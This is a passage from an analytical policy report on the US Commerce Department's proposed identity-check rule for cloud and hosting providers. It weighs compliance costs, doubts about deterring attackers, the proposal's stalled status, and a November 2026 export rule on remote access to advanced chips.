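The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed to a different census category, which covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting and had over 17,000 entities in 2021. This category matches the services in dispute better, but it is too broad because it includes companies that only enter or scan data for clients. It may also miss companies that sell hosting as a sideline.

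The figure of 25 represents the leading providers, 1,837 adds possible resellers, and 17,000 is the size of a whole industry. None of them is a count of the firms that meet the definition. If IaaS means only rented servers, the true number is probably well above 25, since many small hosts rent them out, but well below 17,000. If it also covers every web host, the number would be much closer to the coalition's figure.

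The number of firms covered would greatly affect the total cost. Commerce estimated that the rule would cost American companies between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. At the same average costs per firm, 17,000 firms would pay between about $184 million and $1.6 billion. According to the coalition, Commerce planned for two full-time employees to monitor compliance. If 17,000 firms each submitted an annual certification, those employees would have about 14 minutes for each.

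### What a check would cost

Commerce expected an identity check to take an operations manager 20 minutes. At $118 an hour, including benefits and overhead, that comes to about $39 per customer. The coalition responded with a 2022 survey by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software, which found that global banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review.

Bank reviews are a weak comparison for the customer checks in Commerce's rule. The surveyed banks took between 31 and 210 days to complete a review, much longer than it takes to open an ordinary checking account. Most of the banks did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had at least 500 people working on them. Even a bank with 500 staff and 4,000 reviews a month would spend about 20 working hours on each. Reviews that long probably involve companies with complicated ownership, and banks also have to look into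 where a customer's money comes from. Commerce's rule would mostly require a cloud provider to collect contact and payment details and confirm who the customer is.

The comparison is fairer for business customers, because the provider would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the business. The coalition said that service providers rarely ask for this information now and that it is often confidential. Twenty minutes may be enough to check one person's passport, but it seems too short to identify the owners of a foreign company with several layers of ownership.

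A hypothetical small web host has 5,000 customers who each pay $10 a month, or $600,000 a year in total. It gains 1,200 customers a year, 300 of them foreign. The table uses Commerce's lower estimates for the fixed costs. Its right-hand column uses the bank survey and an estimate that one of the coalition's members made for smaller companies.

| Cost to the host | Commerce's figures | Figures cited by the coalition |
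|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule and setting up a program | $11,246 | $1 million or more |
| Checking 300 new foreign customers | $11,700 a year | $150,000 to $1.35 million a year |
| Updating and certifying the program | $6,601 a year | No separate figure |

The host would spend about 5 percent of its revenue on complying with the rule in the first year and 3 percent a year after that, according to Commerce's figures. The coalition's figures put the cost at more than a year's revenue before the host has checked any customer's identity.

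Commerce's figure for the individual checks is probably closer to the truth, but its set-up estimate looks much too low. Commerce allowed 80 hours of a manager's time to develop a program and nothing for engineers. The coalition argued that providers would have to rebuild their sign-up process, hire an identity-verification company and store sensitive records securely. A small host could buy some of this ready-made, so $1 million may be too high, and the member who supplied that figure stood to benefit from a high estimate. But $11,246 seems unlikely to cover all the work.

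The host would also have to work out which of its 1,200 new customers were foreign. If it decided the only safe way was to check them all, the yearly cost of checks would rise from $11,700 to $46,800 at Commerce's rate.

The number of customers matters even more for some of the disputed services. Commerce assumed that each provider would have 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year to check. A CDN or VPN company may have far more, and many may be free accounts, which the definition includes. If a CDN company signed up 100,000 foreign users for a free plan, it would have to spend $3.9 million checking them. The company would probably stop offering the plan to foreigners.

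### Whether checks would deter attackers

In September 2023, four months before Commerce published its proposal, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) concluded that the checks probably would not keep attackers out, which is what might have justified these costs. NSTAC's members are mostly senior executives of telecommunications and technology companies.

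The coalition quoted the committee's report at length. NSTAC found that the identity checks in Trump's 2021 order "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign attackers' abuse of American infrastructure and might cause friction with allies. It recommended that the government develop a framework of best practices against abuse before considering requiring checks.

NSTAC gave several reasons. Attackers could use stolen or invented identities, and the market for these would grow with demand. Most attackers already route their activity through at least one intermediary, and some break into legitimate customers' servers. A check at sign-up doesn't catch the attackers who break in, because the customer who passed it is genuine. Attackers could also move to uncooperative providers in other countries.

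The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because foreign attackers can already rent servers abroad and some choose American ones anyway, perhaps because American companies are less likely to block traffic from a familiar domestic provider. Driving those attackers to foreign servers would be a modest success. The argument about stolen identities is harder to answer, especially when the hackers work for a government and can get convincing documents.

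NSTAC considered whether checks would reduce abuse, but Trump's order was also meant to help investigators. An attacker who signs up with a false name still leaves a payment record and the internet addresses from which the account was used. These might help investigators even if the check deterred nobody. But providers already tend to collect an email address and a payment method, so the extra benefit might be small.

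NSTAC's members knew the industry well, but some of their companies would have had to pay for the checks. The committee also based its conclusion on judgment rather than measurement, and said that nobody had briefed it on "any rigorous studies" of the trade-offs between policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones.

Commerce had no better evidence. It said that it could not calculate the number of attacks with certainty and lacked the data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits. It argued instead that attacks are costly and becoming more frequent. That is a good reason to act against them, but it does little to show whether identity checks would work.

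Other critics shared NSTAC's doubts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited the committee's report and called KYC requirements "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the order's goal but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

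The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that IaaS is safer than an ordinary computer because a provider can watch for abuse and stop it, whereas a criminal can buy a used laptop, connect to any open Wi-Fi network and then throw the laptop away. But a used laptop doesn't help a hacker in another country who wants an attack to come from inside the United States, which is easy to arrange by renting an American server.

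Most of this evidence is about cloud services in general. For the disputed services, the questions are whether attackers use them and whether checks by American providers would catch those attackers. Two recent cases suggest that attackers do use proxies and some companies that call themselves CDNs.

In May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Funnull, a company in the Philippines that marketed itself as a content delivery network. The Treasury said Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them for fake investment sites. In January 2026 Google disrupted IPIDEA, a network of residential proxies, which relay traffic through people's home devices. Google had seen hundreds of hacking groups use it in one week.

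Both cases support Commerce's view that attackers want more than rented servers, but they give little support to the wide definition. Funnull was a foreign customer of cloud companies, so the useful checks would have been on Funnull itself and, through the reseller duty, on its customers. Those checks could apply even if CDNs did not count as IaaS, as long as the services Funnull bought did. With residential proxies, the rule would matter only if a US person ran the network. An attacker who had to show identification to an American VPN company could switch to a foreign proxy network in minutes and still reach American targets through home internet connections in the US.

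Neither case involves domain name resolution or an ordinary CDN that stores copies of its customers' pages, so the argument for identity checks on those services still lacks a good example.

### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and there is no sign that Commerce has since issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed its status as "processing consultation". *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, also lists it as proposed but not enacted. There is also no sign of a planned date for the proposal (RIN 0694-AJ35) in the federal regulatory agenda. Providers do not have to follow a rule that is only proposed.

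The rule is based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, Biden's AI order, in January 2025, including its instructions on AI reports and foreign resellers. Trump's own 2021 order, the source of the identity checks and the definition, still appears to be in force.

Commerce could therefore still finish the part of the rule that caused most of the argument about CDNs and VPNs. It might even keep some of the reseller checks, because the 2021 order also mentions foreign "sub-lessees". The AI reports would be harder to revive without a new order from the president. Commerce would probably want new comments, since its estimates and much of its evidence are several years old.

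### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

In November 2026 Commerce did regulate some foreign use of cloud computing, but through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November, while the public could still comment on it.

Until then, a Chinese company that export controls kept from buying advanced American chips could often rent time on them in another country. The bureau had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau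 said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips.

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data center that later starts serving such a customer also needs a license, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to get one. The bureau made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

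Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in the values it works on. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The rule adds together "linked" data centers that work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

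In 2024, BSA and the Chamber asked Commerce to limit the AI reports to training runs that used more than 10^26 computing operations. The Chamber also wanted a limit based on the type of chip. Like their proposals, the new rule has a numerical threshold and applies only to listed types of advanced chip, but its threshold is for the speed of the hardware, not the total amount of computing. A cluster at the threshold of 12 million TPP can perform about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second, so even at full speed it would need more than four years to reach 10^26.

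The new threshold therefore applies to much smaller clusters than BSA and the Chamber had in mind. It also applies when a customer only runs AI models without training any. One advantage is that the data center can tell whether it has reached the threshold from the number and type of chips it provides, without having to find out how the customer uses them.

Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check their customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. Commerce's 2024 proposal set a minimum stake of 25 percent, and these checks have no minimum. They are stricter in that respect, but they affect far fewer businesses. A CDN or VPN company that doesn't provide large amounts of advanced computing doesn't have to do them.

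The new rule also applies whether a customer uses IaaS or PaaS, because it covers both direct and indirect access to computing power. It treats a Chinese company that trains a model on a managed machine-learning platform the same as one that rents the servers and installs its own software. BSA's redraft would have exempted the first company.

But the new rule doesn't entirely replace the AI reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security described it as a control on chips sent to overseas data centers. The 2024 proposal would also have covered a foreign customer training a model on servers in Virginia, and its reports would have covered customers from every foreign country, including allies.

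The rule also does not settle the argument about cybercrime, because its purpose is to keep powerful computing away from particular countries, and most hackers need far fewer than 760 advanced chips. But it does show that Commerce can regulate AI computing without a broad definition of IaaS.
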